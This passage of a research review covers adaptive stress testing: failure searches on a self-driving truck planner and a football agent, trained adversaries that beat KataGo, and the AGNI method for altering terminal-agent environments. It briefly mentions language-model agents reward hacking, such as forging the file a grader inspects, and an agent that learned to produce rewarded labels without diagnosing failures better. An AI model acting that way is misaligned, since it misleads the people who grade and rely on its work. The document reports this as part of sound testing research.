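Most published demonstrations of adaptive stress testing on road vehicles used simple academic driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the planning software of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

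They compared it with a second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together. Both methods trained for 1,000 episodes before the evaluation:

| Method | Evaluation episodes | Collision rate | Average log-likelihood of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | not reported |
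| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means a more plausible sequence of errors. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision almost every time, but its errors were much less plausible and its collisions tended to follow a single pattern. Diffusion-based sampling caused only nine collisions, but these were more varied, and the errors that led to them were about as plausible as ordinary random errors. A tester looking for different kinds of faults may therefore prefer diffusion-based sampling.

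Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions. In four of them, it would have had to brake harder than it physically could, so they attributed only the other five to the planner.

The 2,000 random episodes without a collision support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.15% for this one manoeuvre under the assumed errors. An adaptive search that finds no failures gives no comparable figure. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists as an open question how confident a tester can be that a system is safe after such a search.

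### When other agents fail differently

Uesato and colleagues assume that weaker versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the finished one, and acknowledge that their method won't work if the failures look nothing alike. This could happen if training removes the common faults and leaves only unusual ones, or introduces a fault that no earlier version had.

In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained failure predictors on data from the agent under test and on data from other agents. They then measured how well each predictor ranked the tested agent's failures above its successes, using average precision, a score from 0 to 1.

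| Task | Predictor trained on the tested agent | Two predictors trained on other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents chase a fourth | 0.15 | 0.08 and 0.07 |
| Three agents reach landmarks without colliding | 0.67 | 0.12 and 0.31 |
| A two-legged robot crosses obstacles | 0.21 | 0.18 and 0.12 |

In the first two tasks, the other agents were different versions of the tested agent, so even closely related agents can be poor predictors of its failures. A weak predictor may still find failures faster than random testing, but these results give reason to doubt that speed-ups of a thousandfold or more are typical.

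Yang and colleagues improve the predictor by retraining it on test results as they arrive. In the landmark task, this raised its score from 0.12 to 0.59 over 150,000 tests. A faster version combines three predictors and adjusts how much each one counts. It reached 0.54 after only 10,000 tests. However, one of the three had been trained on the tested agent, and a tester facing a new agent wouldn't have such a predictor.

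Their method also draws some conditions at random, so that the search isn't limited to those with a high predicted risk of failure. In the chasing task, the final score was 0.156 when a fifth of the tests were random and 0.127 when none were.

Lin and colleagues search for failures without using other agents. They begin with the conditions that look hardest from the task description, such as a high initial speed, and then spread tests evenly over the design space. The even spread is necessary because an agent can pass a difficult task and fail an easier one. Their method needed less than half as many tests as random testing to find a first failure. They also found that some failures fill regions of the design space while others are isolated points. A predictor can learn the outline of a region from a few examples, but examples of failure elsewhere may not help it predict an isolated point.

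### Conditions with no known probability

Both importance weighting and adaptive stress testing require estimates of how likely each condition is. Aviation has unusually plentiful data for this. As Katz and colleagues describe, researchers built the encounter models for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. For new types of aircraft there may be too little data, in which case modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

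Warner and colleagues had no measurements of the truck's real sensor errors, so they assumed a distribution and treated it as an upper limit, arguing that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. Their method calculates likelihood as if the error at each moment were independent of the others. Ten large errors in a row, each with a probability of 1%, would then have a combined probability of 10^−20. If a misaligned sensor caused all ten, and one truck in 1,000 had such a sensor, the real probability would be about one in 1,000, and the search would rank a fairly common fault as practically impossible.

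A condition missing from the model has a probability of zero, so importance weighting gives any failure it causes a weight of zero, and adaptive stress testing gives the adversary a reward of log 0, or minus infinity, for choosing it. Lee and colleagues' simulator had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so their search could not have produced a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the advice. A tester looking for any failure, however unlikely, doesn't need probabilities and could add such conditions to the simulator without knowing how common they are, but would first have to think of them.

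Flight tests are less limited in this way, because engineers don't have to specify the conditions in advance. Katz and colleagues report that during ACAS X's development, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters and found several performance problems. Airline pilots then flew with the system in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months, which showed that its traffic alerts and tracking of other aircraft still needed changes.

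## Searching for weaknesses in expert football and Go agents

Developers of game-playing agents usually measure strength by how often an agent wins. Two groups of researchers looked for serious weaknesses in agents that do very well on this measure. One group searched for starting positions that a frozen football agent handles badly, and the other trained opponents to beat a frozen Go agent. Neither group tried to estimate how often the failures would occur in normal play.

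### An archive of football positions

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) introduced a search called MADRID and applied it to TiZero, an agent that plays the simulated football game Google Research Football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and beat earlier agents by a wide margin. It controls a team's ten outfield players, while the game's software controls the goalkeeper. Each player receives 268 numbers describing the match and chooses among 19 actions, such as passing, shooting or running in a given direction.

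A level in MADRID is a starting position, which consists of two coordinates for the ball and two for each of the 20 outfield players. Play lasts at most 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match, and stops as soon as either side scores.

A search for the highest regret alone could return many versions of the same failure. MADRID therefore uses MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, meaning one that looks for a collection of solutions that are good and different from one another. MAP-Elites sorts solutions into cells by features the designer chooses and keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. It keeps a mediocre solution if the cell contains nothing better, and later changes to that solution can produce a very good one in another cell.

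MADRID's cells divide the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is. There is a separate set of 160 cells for each of 51 reference agents, which makes 8,160 cells in total. Of the reference agents, 48 are versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the other three are simple bots that come with the game. After filling some cells with random positions, the search repeats four steps:

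1. Choose a stored position and the reference agent that goes with it.
2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Estimate TiZero's regret on the new position by comparing TiZero with the reference agent, and average the result over four repeats.
4. Find the cell for the ball's new location. Store the position there if the cell is empty or if the new regret is higher than that of the position already in it.

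A run of 5,000 iterations took about 8.5 days on one graphics processor. The search only needs to run TiZero and the reference agents, and does not use TiZero's internal workings.

### How the regret comes to 1

PAIRED estimates regret from a single second agent, and MADRID does the same with each of its 51 reference agents. For a given position, the estimate is

(reference agent's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against a copy of itself).

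An agent's result is 1 if its team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. Suppose the ball is just outside the penalty area. When the reference agent controls the attacking team, it passes to an unmarked teammate, who scores against TiZero's defenders, so its result is 1. When TiZero controls the attacking team in the same position, it shoots from a narrow angle and the goalkeeper saves the shot. Nobody scores before time runs out, so TiZero's result is 0. The regret is 1 − 0 = 1.

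The regret can also come to 1 in another way, as the second row of this table shows:

| Reference agent against TiZero | TiZero against its copy | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (1) | No goal (0) | 1 |
| No goal (0) | Concedes (−1) | 1 |
| Scores (1) | Concedes (−1) | 2 |
| Scores (1) | Scores (1) | 0 |

One stored position had an estimated regret of 1.75. This could mean that the reference agent scored in all four repeats, while TiZero conceded in three and neither side scored in its fourth.

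TiZero controls the opposing team in both matches, so a regret of 1 isn't enough to tell what went wrong. In the first row, TiZero may have attacked badly against its copy, defended badly against the reference agent, or both. Someone has to watch the two recordings to find out.

A reference agent only has to do better than TiZero from one particular position, not overall, and with 51 reference agents there is a good chance that at least one will. PAIRED's blind spot remains wherever all 51 fail too, and the 48 that come from TiZero's training probably share some of its weaknesses. The three bots follow rules that programmers wrote, so they are more likely to have different strengths.

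### The mistakes that the search found

On random positions the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was stronger than the reference agents. On the positions that MADRID generated, a nominally weaker agent did better than TiZero in about 90% of cases. The reference agents scored against TiZero about 70% of the time.

The search kept those positions because TiZero did badly on them, so the 90% is not an overall failure rate. It does show that an agent can be stronger on average than its predecessors and still lose to them in many situations. The search found high-regret positions with the ball in every part of the pitch, though regret tended to be highest when the ball was near the opponent's goal.

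Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. One drew random positions and kept no archive, and its average regret stayed slightly below zero. The other kept MADRID's archive but filled it with new random positions instead of altered copies of stored ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first but then fell behind. In mazes, ACCEL's edits had a similar advantage over new random levels.

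Some of the estimated regret is probably luck, because each cell keeps the highest of many estimates, each based on only four repeats. The simpler search with an archive benefits from the same kind of luck, so luck alone is unlikely to explain MADRID's lead over it. A tester should still replay the stored positions, as Rutherford and colleagues did with their worst levels.

The researchers watched the highest-ranking positions and identified 11 kinds of mistake. The most glaring was that TiZero sometimes shot into its own goal without pressure from opponents. It also often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick. In front of the opponent's goal, it shot from narrow angles, hesitated until the goalkeeper took the ball, or failed to pass to a better-placed teammate. In some positions the team ran back towards its own goal and left a single attacker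 without support.

TiZero made several mistakes because its players always sprint. They missed easy chances by shooting at full speed, whereas the reference agents stopped sprinting before they shot. In defence, TiZero's players tried to block opponents rather than take the ball, and an opponent could get past three of them by walking with it.

The choice of reference agent affected which mistakes were found. Versions of TiZero from late in its training exposed the most severe weaknesses, while the bots revealed about as much regret as versions from the middle of training. But the bots regularly passed to the best-placed teammate, which TiZero did not. The bots most often exposed hesitation before shooting.

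MADRID's search recorded only the ball's location, the reference agent and the regret. It found the 11 mistakes without anyone having listed them beforehand, although people had to recognise and name them. Because the search didn't record the type of mistake, different cells can hold the same one, such as an offside pass on the left and another on the right. A tester who wants a variety of mistakes could define the cells by what the agent does, for example whether it passes, shoots or keeps the ball.

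### Whether the positions could occur in a match

MADRID first places the players at random over almost the entire pitch, without regard to formation. It then moves players around without checking whether ordinary play could lead to the new positions. Some of the stored positions may therefore never occur in a match.

The reference agents do better from the same odd positions, which shows that TiZero's failures are avoidable, but not that they would happen in a match. TiZero's network also has a memory of what has happened so far, and unlike in a real match, at the start of a level that memory contains nothing about how the players reached their positions.

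Some mistakes depend less than others on the starting position. An opponent can walk with the ball in any match, and players are often offside in ordinary play, so those weaknesses would probably matter in real matches. A scattered formation may have caused one team to run the wrong way, so it is harder to tell whether that mistake would also occur in real matches. A tester could find out by starting from positions recorded in full matches, much as Uesato and colleagues took their humanoid's starting poses from another agent's successful episodes.

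### Varying the opponent

Another way to avoid unrealistic positions is to start every game normally and change the opponent. An opponent is part of an agent's environment because its moves affect what the agent's actions achieve.

In some games, a search has to vary the opponent and the level together. In experiments on training, Samvelyan measured an agent's regret in a laser-tag game and a racing game, on 16 random levels against a range of opponents. Pairing the level with the highest average regret and the opponent with the highest average regret did not produce the combination with the highest regret. In a hypothetical case, an agent's regret on level X is 0.9 against opponent 1 and 0.1 against opponent 2, and on level Y it is 0.5 against opponent 1 and 0.6 against opponent 2. Level Y and opponent 1 have the higher averages, so a search that chose the level and opponent separately would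 find a regret of only 0.5 and miss the 0.9.

An adversarial opponent can also ruin a game instead of exposing a weakness. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which both players can benefit. An adversary that aimed only to lower its partner's reward refused to collect coins, and every agent in the test scored zero. As with the sealed maze, these zeros give no information about the agents. Two other kinds of adversary, designed to rule out such sabotage, still found weaknesses in frozen agents. The problem doesn't arise in Go, where one player's loss is the other's win.

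### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 points, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves with a neural network and a search that simulates possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, or simulated steps per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

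Another method had added two stones to the board to make KataGo play badly. Wang and colleagues object that this is unrealistic because it makes KataGo appear to have played a bad move itself. Their adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any player, so every position in its games arose through legal play.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. An ordinary Go program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on any position, but not access to its weights.

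An adversary with an untrained network would lose almost every game against the finished KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against a weaker version saved during KataGo's training. They moved on to stronger versions once the adversary won often enough. After it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gradually increased the number of visits in KataGo's search.

The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules. It claimed one corner and scattered a few stones through the territory KataGo controlled elsewhere. Under the rules for computer Go, KataGo had to capture those stones to get the points, but it passed too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

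The researchers repaired this weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. When they repeated the search against the repaired KataGo, a new adversary found an entirely different weakness:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
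| Repaired | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Extra search helped KataGo, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the second adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days (about six years) on a single graphics processor, or about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

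Attacks did not always carry over between versions of KataGo. An attack on the strongest version also worked against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an earlier one. An attack on the earliest of the three failed against both later versions. The failure predictors for driving and humanoid control rely on the assumption that weaker versions of an agent reveal the faults of the finished one, and these results are another reason to doubt that this is always true.

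### Rings of stones

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

To locate the fault, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. KataGo's network processed them similarly up to its 25th layer, but a few parts of the 26th layer responded very differently. Training that made KataGo more resistant to the attack changed those same parts.

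The adversary is a weak Go player that even human amateurs can beat. The amateurs are in effect reference agents, because their wins show that KataGo's defeats were avoidable.

One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Playing on a public server, the researcher beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. The researcher even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. People have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

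A match in July 2026 gives an idea of how strong KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, but he had a two-stone head start and extra thinking time, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms. The researcher had beaten an earlier version while giving it a nine-stone head start.

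Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as an opponent and a teacher since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. This is strong evidence that an adaptive search can find an obstacle that nobody anticipated, even for an agent that many experts have examined. The obstacle was always in the design space, since anyone playing KataGo could have built the same ring. The search could only reveal failures caused by an opponent's moves, so it would have missed a fault in the program that displays the board, for example.

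### Repairing KataGo and searching again

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new version won all 50 games against the adversary using only 32 visits. After more training against versions trained this way, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

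In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They trained new adversaries against each of three defences.

The first defence extended the one KataGo's developers were already using, adding more practice on a wider range of ring positions. In the second, KataGo trained to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then trained to beat the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The third used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. With enough search, the program reached the level of top human players.

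New adversaries defeated all three:

| Defended system | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
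| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the first row was new. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one back. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the adversary saves a group of stones that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The researchers found this attack by starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to build rings, which encouraged exploration.

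All the other successful attacks in the table used rings of different sizes, positions and contents. A human player finds these variants about equally easy to handle, but practice against one did not reliably protect KataGo against the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause is learning by self-play, because an agent that plays only against itself has little reason to explore such positions.

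The defences did make attacks harder. More search reduced the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a research summary by the institute FAR.AI. The separate adversary, which won 81% of its games after the nine-round arms race, won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Even so, training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the system it attacked.

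The arms race also showed that a search for weaknesses can fail even when the agent has them. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo that they had trained to beat, so a tester who stopped after one of those rounds might have thought that KataGo had become more secure. But the ninth adversary beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search. The researchers conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably become stuck during training.

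Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist those particular attacks. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, which would require a faster way to find them. Training does little to push an adversary that already wins towards a different attack, so an archive like MADRID's could help. The archive's cells might separate rings by size and contents, but someone would have to know about rings to choose those features. Starting each search from a different, less specialised adversary does not require that knowledge, and Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack this way.

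Newer networks recognise rings better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games against the original ring adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, their network lost 23.9%, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional one. But that adversary had trained to beat KataGo, and they did not train a new one against their own network. This matters because Tseng and colleagues' transformer program lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78% at 65,536 visits to one that had trained against it.

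KataGo now has transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. To learn whether these networks still misjudge rings, a tester would have to train new adversaries against them.

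## AGNI: breaking the assumptions of terminal agents

A terminal agent is a language model that operates a computer by typing commands and reading the text that comes back. Its tasks range from summarising log files to repairing broken software. A task that is easy on one computer can be hard on another, because a tool may be missing, a folder locked or a setting different. A fixed test suite usually includes only one setup for each task.

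*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) introduced AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), an automated method that records how a capable agent solves a task, looks for an assumption the agent made, and changes the computer so that the assumption is no longer true. Like the adversaries trained to beat KataGo, AGNI exploits the habits of a particular agent, but it changes the agent's surroundings instead of an opponent's moves.

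### From a successful attempt to a changed computer

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard suite of 89 hand-made tasks for terminal agents. Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer system with its own files and programs), automatic tests that grade the result, and a reference solution. Singh and colleagues write a task as (I, E, G), where I is the instruction, E is the environment and G is the grader. AGNI replaces E with an altered environment E′ and leaves I and G unchanged.

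The researchers applied AGNI to Terminal-Bench 2.0, to another suite called TB-Lite, and to the tasks from *Endless Terminals* (2026), a program that generates terminal tasks without human help. The same language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, carried out every stage:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI continues only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and the reference solution, and lists the conditions they relied on that the instruction doesn't guarantee.
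3. It proposes changes that would break these assumptions, with five proposals for each suitable category. The categories are what the agent can observe, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do, and what effects its commands have.
4. After removing near-duplicates and unpromising proposals, it builds the altered environment and writes a solution adapted to it.

For example, in a successful attempt, the agent may save its results in a folder called /workspace, on the unstated assumption that the folder is writable. AGNI can make the folder read-only. The agent then has to notice that saving failed, find out why, and either restore write access or complete the task another way.

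Some of AGNI's changes produce no error message. In one TB-Lite task, the agent must count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a set of log files. AGNI stored the same logs in UTF-16, a text encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters of these words, so an ordinary text search ran without an error and found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another attempt, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and concluded that the words weren't there.

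### Checking that a change is a fair test

Many possible changes would make poor tests. Some would not affect the agent at all, and others would make the task impossible. AGNI keeps an altered task only if it passes these checks:

- **The adapted solution works.** It must satisfy the original grader, which proves that the altered task is solvable. If it fails, GPT-5.5 gets one chance to repair the environment or the solution.
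- **The old solution fails.** If the original reference solution still passes, the change did not break anything that mattered to it.
- **The solver can recover.** GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times without being told about the change, and must succeed at least once.
- **Success requires adaptation.** GPT-5.5 compares successful attempts before and after the change to confirm that it affected them as intended. Every successful attempt on the altered task must show the agent dealing with the changed condition.
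- **No attempt shows reward hacking.** An agent hacks the reward if it tries to satisfy the grader without doing the task, for instance by forging the file that the grader inspects. AGNI discards the task even if the attempt at cheating fails.

The solver's attempts are necessary because GPT-5.5 knows about the change when it writes the adapted solution. That solution could depend on information that an agent working on the task cannot discover, like the position of the goal in the T-shaped mazes. If a solver that was not told about the change succeeds, this shows that an agent can discover enough to finish the task.

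The grader decides the first three checks by running tests, but the other two depend on GPT-5.5's reading of its own attempts. GPT-5.5 also rated how plausibly the final changes could arise in practice, giving 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. Singh and colleagues report no human ratings to compare with these scores.

Unannounced changes occur in practice. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the developers had to fix 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some of them because outside software had changed since they built the tasks.

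### The adaptation gap

Singh and colleagues define the adaptation gap as

success rate on the original tasks − success rate on the altered tasks.

They tested seven models, with five attempts per model on each task. All the models used Terminus 2, a standard program that passes commands and output between a model and the terminal, and could take at most 32 turns per attempt. The average results were:

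| Source of tasks | Pairs | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding. On the Endless Terminals set, the models differed widely. The last column of the next table divides each model's success rate on altered tasks by its rate on the originals:

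| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |

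A developer choosing a model by its score on the original tasks would pick GPT-5.4-mini over Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but both scored more than 12 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini on the altered tasks. The same reversal occurred on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6, which scored within about two points of each other on the original tasks and almost 15 points apart on the altered ones. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than Grok-4.20 on the original Endless Terminals tasks and lower on the altered ones, but this reversal did not occur on the other two sets.

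The selection of the final pairs may have exaggerated GPT-5.4-mini's losses. The researchers wanted changes with small, medium and large effects, and measured those effects on GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model. If they kept many changes that had hurt GPT-5.4-mini, the set would put it at a disadvantage. The mix of difficulties also affects every average in the tables, so the gap doesn't estimate how often agents fail on real computers.

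The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also uneven. AGNI put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage by targeting the assumptions in that model's own attempts, but helped it by discarding every altered task that GPT-5.5 never solved. The changes affected the other models' strategies too. Across all three sets and all seven models, at least 90.7% of attempts on altered tasks used the changed part of the system, and at most 2.7% of successful attempts avoided it.

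A gap can be small simply because the agent rarely succeeded to begin with. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Mistral-Large-3's gap was 14.3 points and GPT-5.4-mini's was 29.3. But Mistral-Large-3 lost about two-thirds of its successes, falling from 21.1% to 6.9%, while GPT-5.4-mini lost about two-fifths, falling from 75.9% to 46.6%.

Letting a model reason longer often helped. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

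### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

An agent can fail an altered task because it never notices the change, misunderstands the cause, or can't find another method. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues first repeated the Endless Terminals test with a short note added to each instruction. The note described the change exactly but gave no advice on handling it.

They measured the benefit as a recovery fraction:

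(success with the note − success without it) / adaptation gap.

Suppose an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 50% of the altered tasks, and 80% of the altered tasks with the note. The note recovers 30 of the 40 points lost, so the recovery fraction is 75%. In the experiment, the average recovery fraction was 71.7%, with individual models between 59.2% and 82.1%. Most of the lost performance therefore came from not knowing what had changed, and less from being unable to work under the new conditions.

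The note can't show whether agents had failed to notice the change or failed to understand it, because it both reveals the change and explains it. It also lets an agent plan correctly from the start, without using any of its 32 turns on a method that won't work.

The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 label the stages that each agent reached. An agent recognises a change when it treats some output as unexpected. It diagnoses the change when it identifies the cause well enough to respond, and it revises its strategy when a new method actually gets past the obstacle. Merely trying another command doesn't count as revision. For GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20, the shares of attempts on altered Endless Terminals tasks were:

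| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the grader | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 were about equally likely to notice that something was wrong. After noticing a problem, GPT-5.5 almost always found the cause, while Grok-4.20 found it only about 69% of the time. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

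Two attempts by GPT-5.4-mini at a TB-Lite task illustrate the difference. The agent had to start a server in the background, and in attempts at the original task it had used the standard command nohup. AGNI added a script of the same name that ran in its place and blocked the server from launching. In both attempts, the agent got the error "Operation not permitted". In one, it read the log, worked out that nohup was the problem and started the server without it. In the other, it kept trying launch commands that used nohup and never got the server running.

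Even among attempts that got past the obstacle, those that diagnosed the cause succeeded more often. When Grok-4.20 revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. The diagnosis may not have caused the success, since changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to handle.

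GPT-5.5 labelled its own attempts as well as its competitors', and it could credit a diagnosis only when the agent's visible reasoning or actions revealed one. The models' reasoning settings also differed, with high effort for GPT-5.5 and reasoning switched off for Grok-4.20. The lack of reasoning can't fully explain Grok-4.20's poor result, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and had the smallest gap on this set.

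Other experiments have found a similar gap between seeing evidence and using it. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the environments of Terminal-Bench tasks. Agents found them in 79% to 81% of runs but used them in only 37% to 50% of cases. Some agents may have ignored a solution because using it looked like cheating, an explanation that doesn't apply to a blocked command. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), tools have meaningless names and their functions can change during a session. Agents learned what each tool did, but after a change they often searched the tools exhaustively when they could have inferred the new arrangement from what they already knew.

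### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to produce training tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three collections of 8,000 tasks each, based on Endless Terminals. The first contained only unaltered tasks. The second combined 4,000 unaltered tasks with altered versions of 4,000 others, and the third contained both the unaltered and altered versions of 4,000 tasks. None of the test tasks appeared in training.

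| Training tasks | Original test tasks | Altered test tasks | Gap in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Unaltered only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Altered versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Both versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary training widened the gap between success on original and altered tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points because the agent became much better at the original tasks. Its success on altered tasks rose slightly, staying at about a fifth of its success rate on the original tasks, so the wider gap doesn't show that it became worse at adapting. Training on altered tasks raised that share to about half.

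Another training method, ECHO, also teaches the model to predict what the terminal will print. Training with ECHO on unaltered tasks alone raised success on altered test tasks to 26.3%, nearly as high as training with GRPO on altered tasks. This may be because an agent that predicts normal output well can more easily spot and interpret abnormal output, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

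The benefit carried over only weakly to TB-Lite. The success rate on its altered tasks was 2.7% after training on unaltered tasks and 5.0% after training on both versions. GPT-5.5 also designed the changes in both the training and test tasks, so the agent may have learned what kinds of change AGNI tends to make. A developer who trains an agent this way would need changes from a different source to test whether it can handle unfamiliar ones.

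The researchers then required the agent to label the purpose of each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels on both versions of the tasks raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%.

Rewarding particular behaviour helped little and sometimes hurt performance. One scheme gave the agent extra reward for trying new fixes after it had labelled a command as diagnosis or revision. The agent then used those labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But its share of failed commands more than doubled, and its success on altered tasks dropped to 25.1%. It learned to produce the labels and the fixes without getting better at finding the causes of failures.

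### How far AGNI searches

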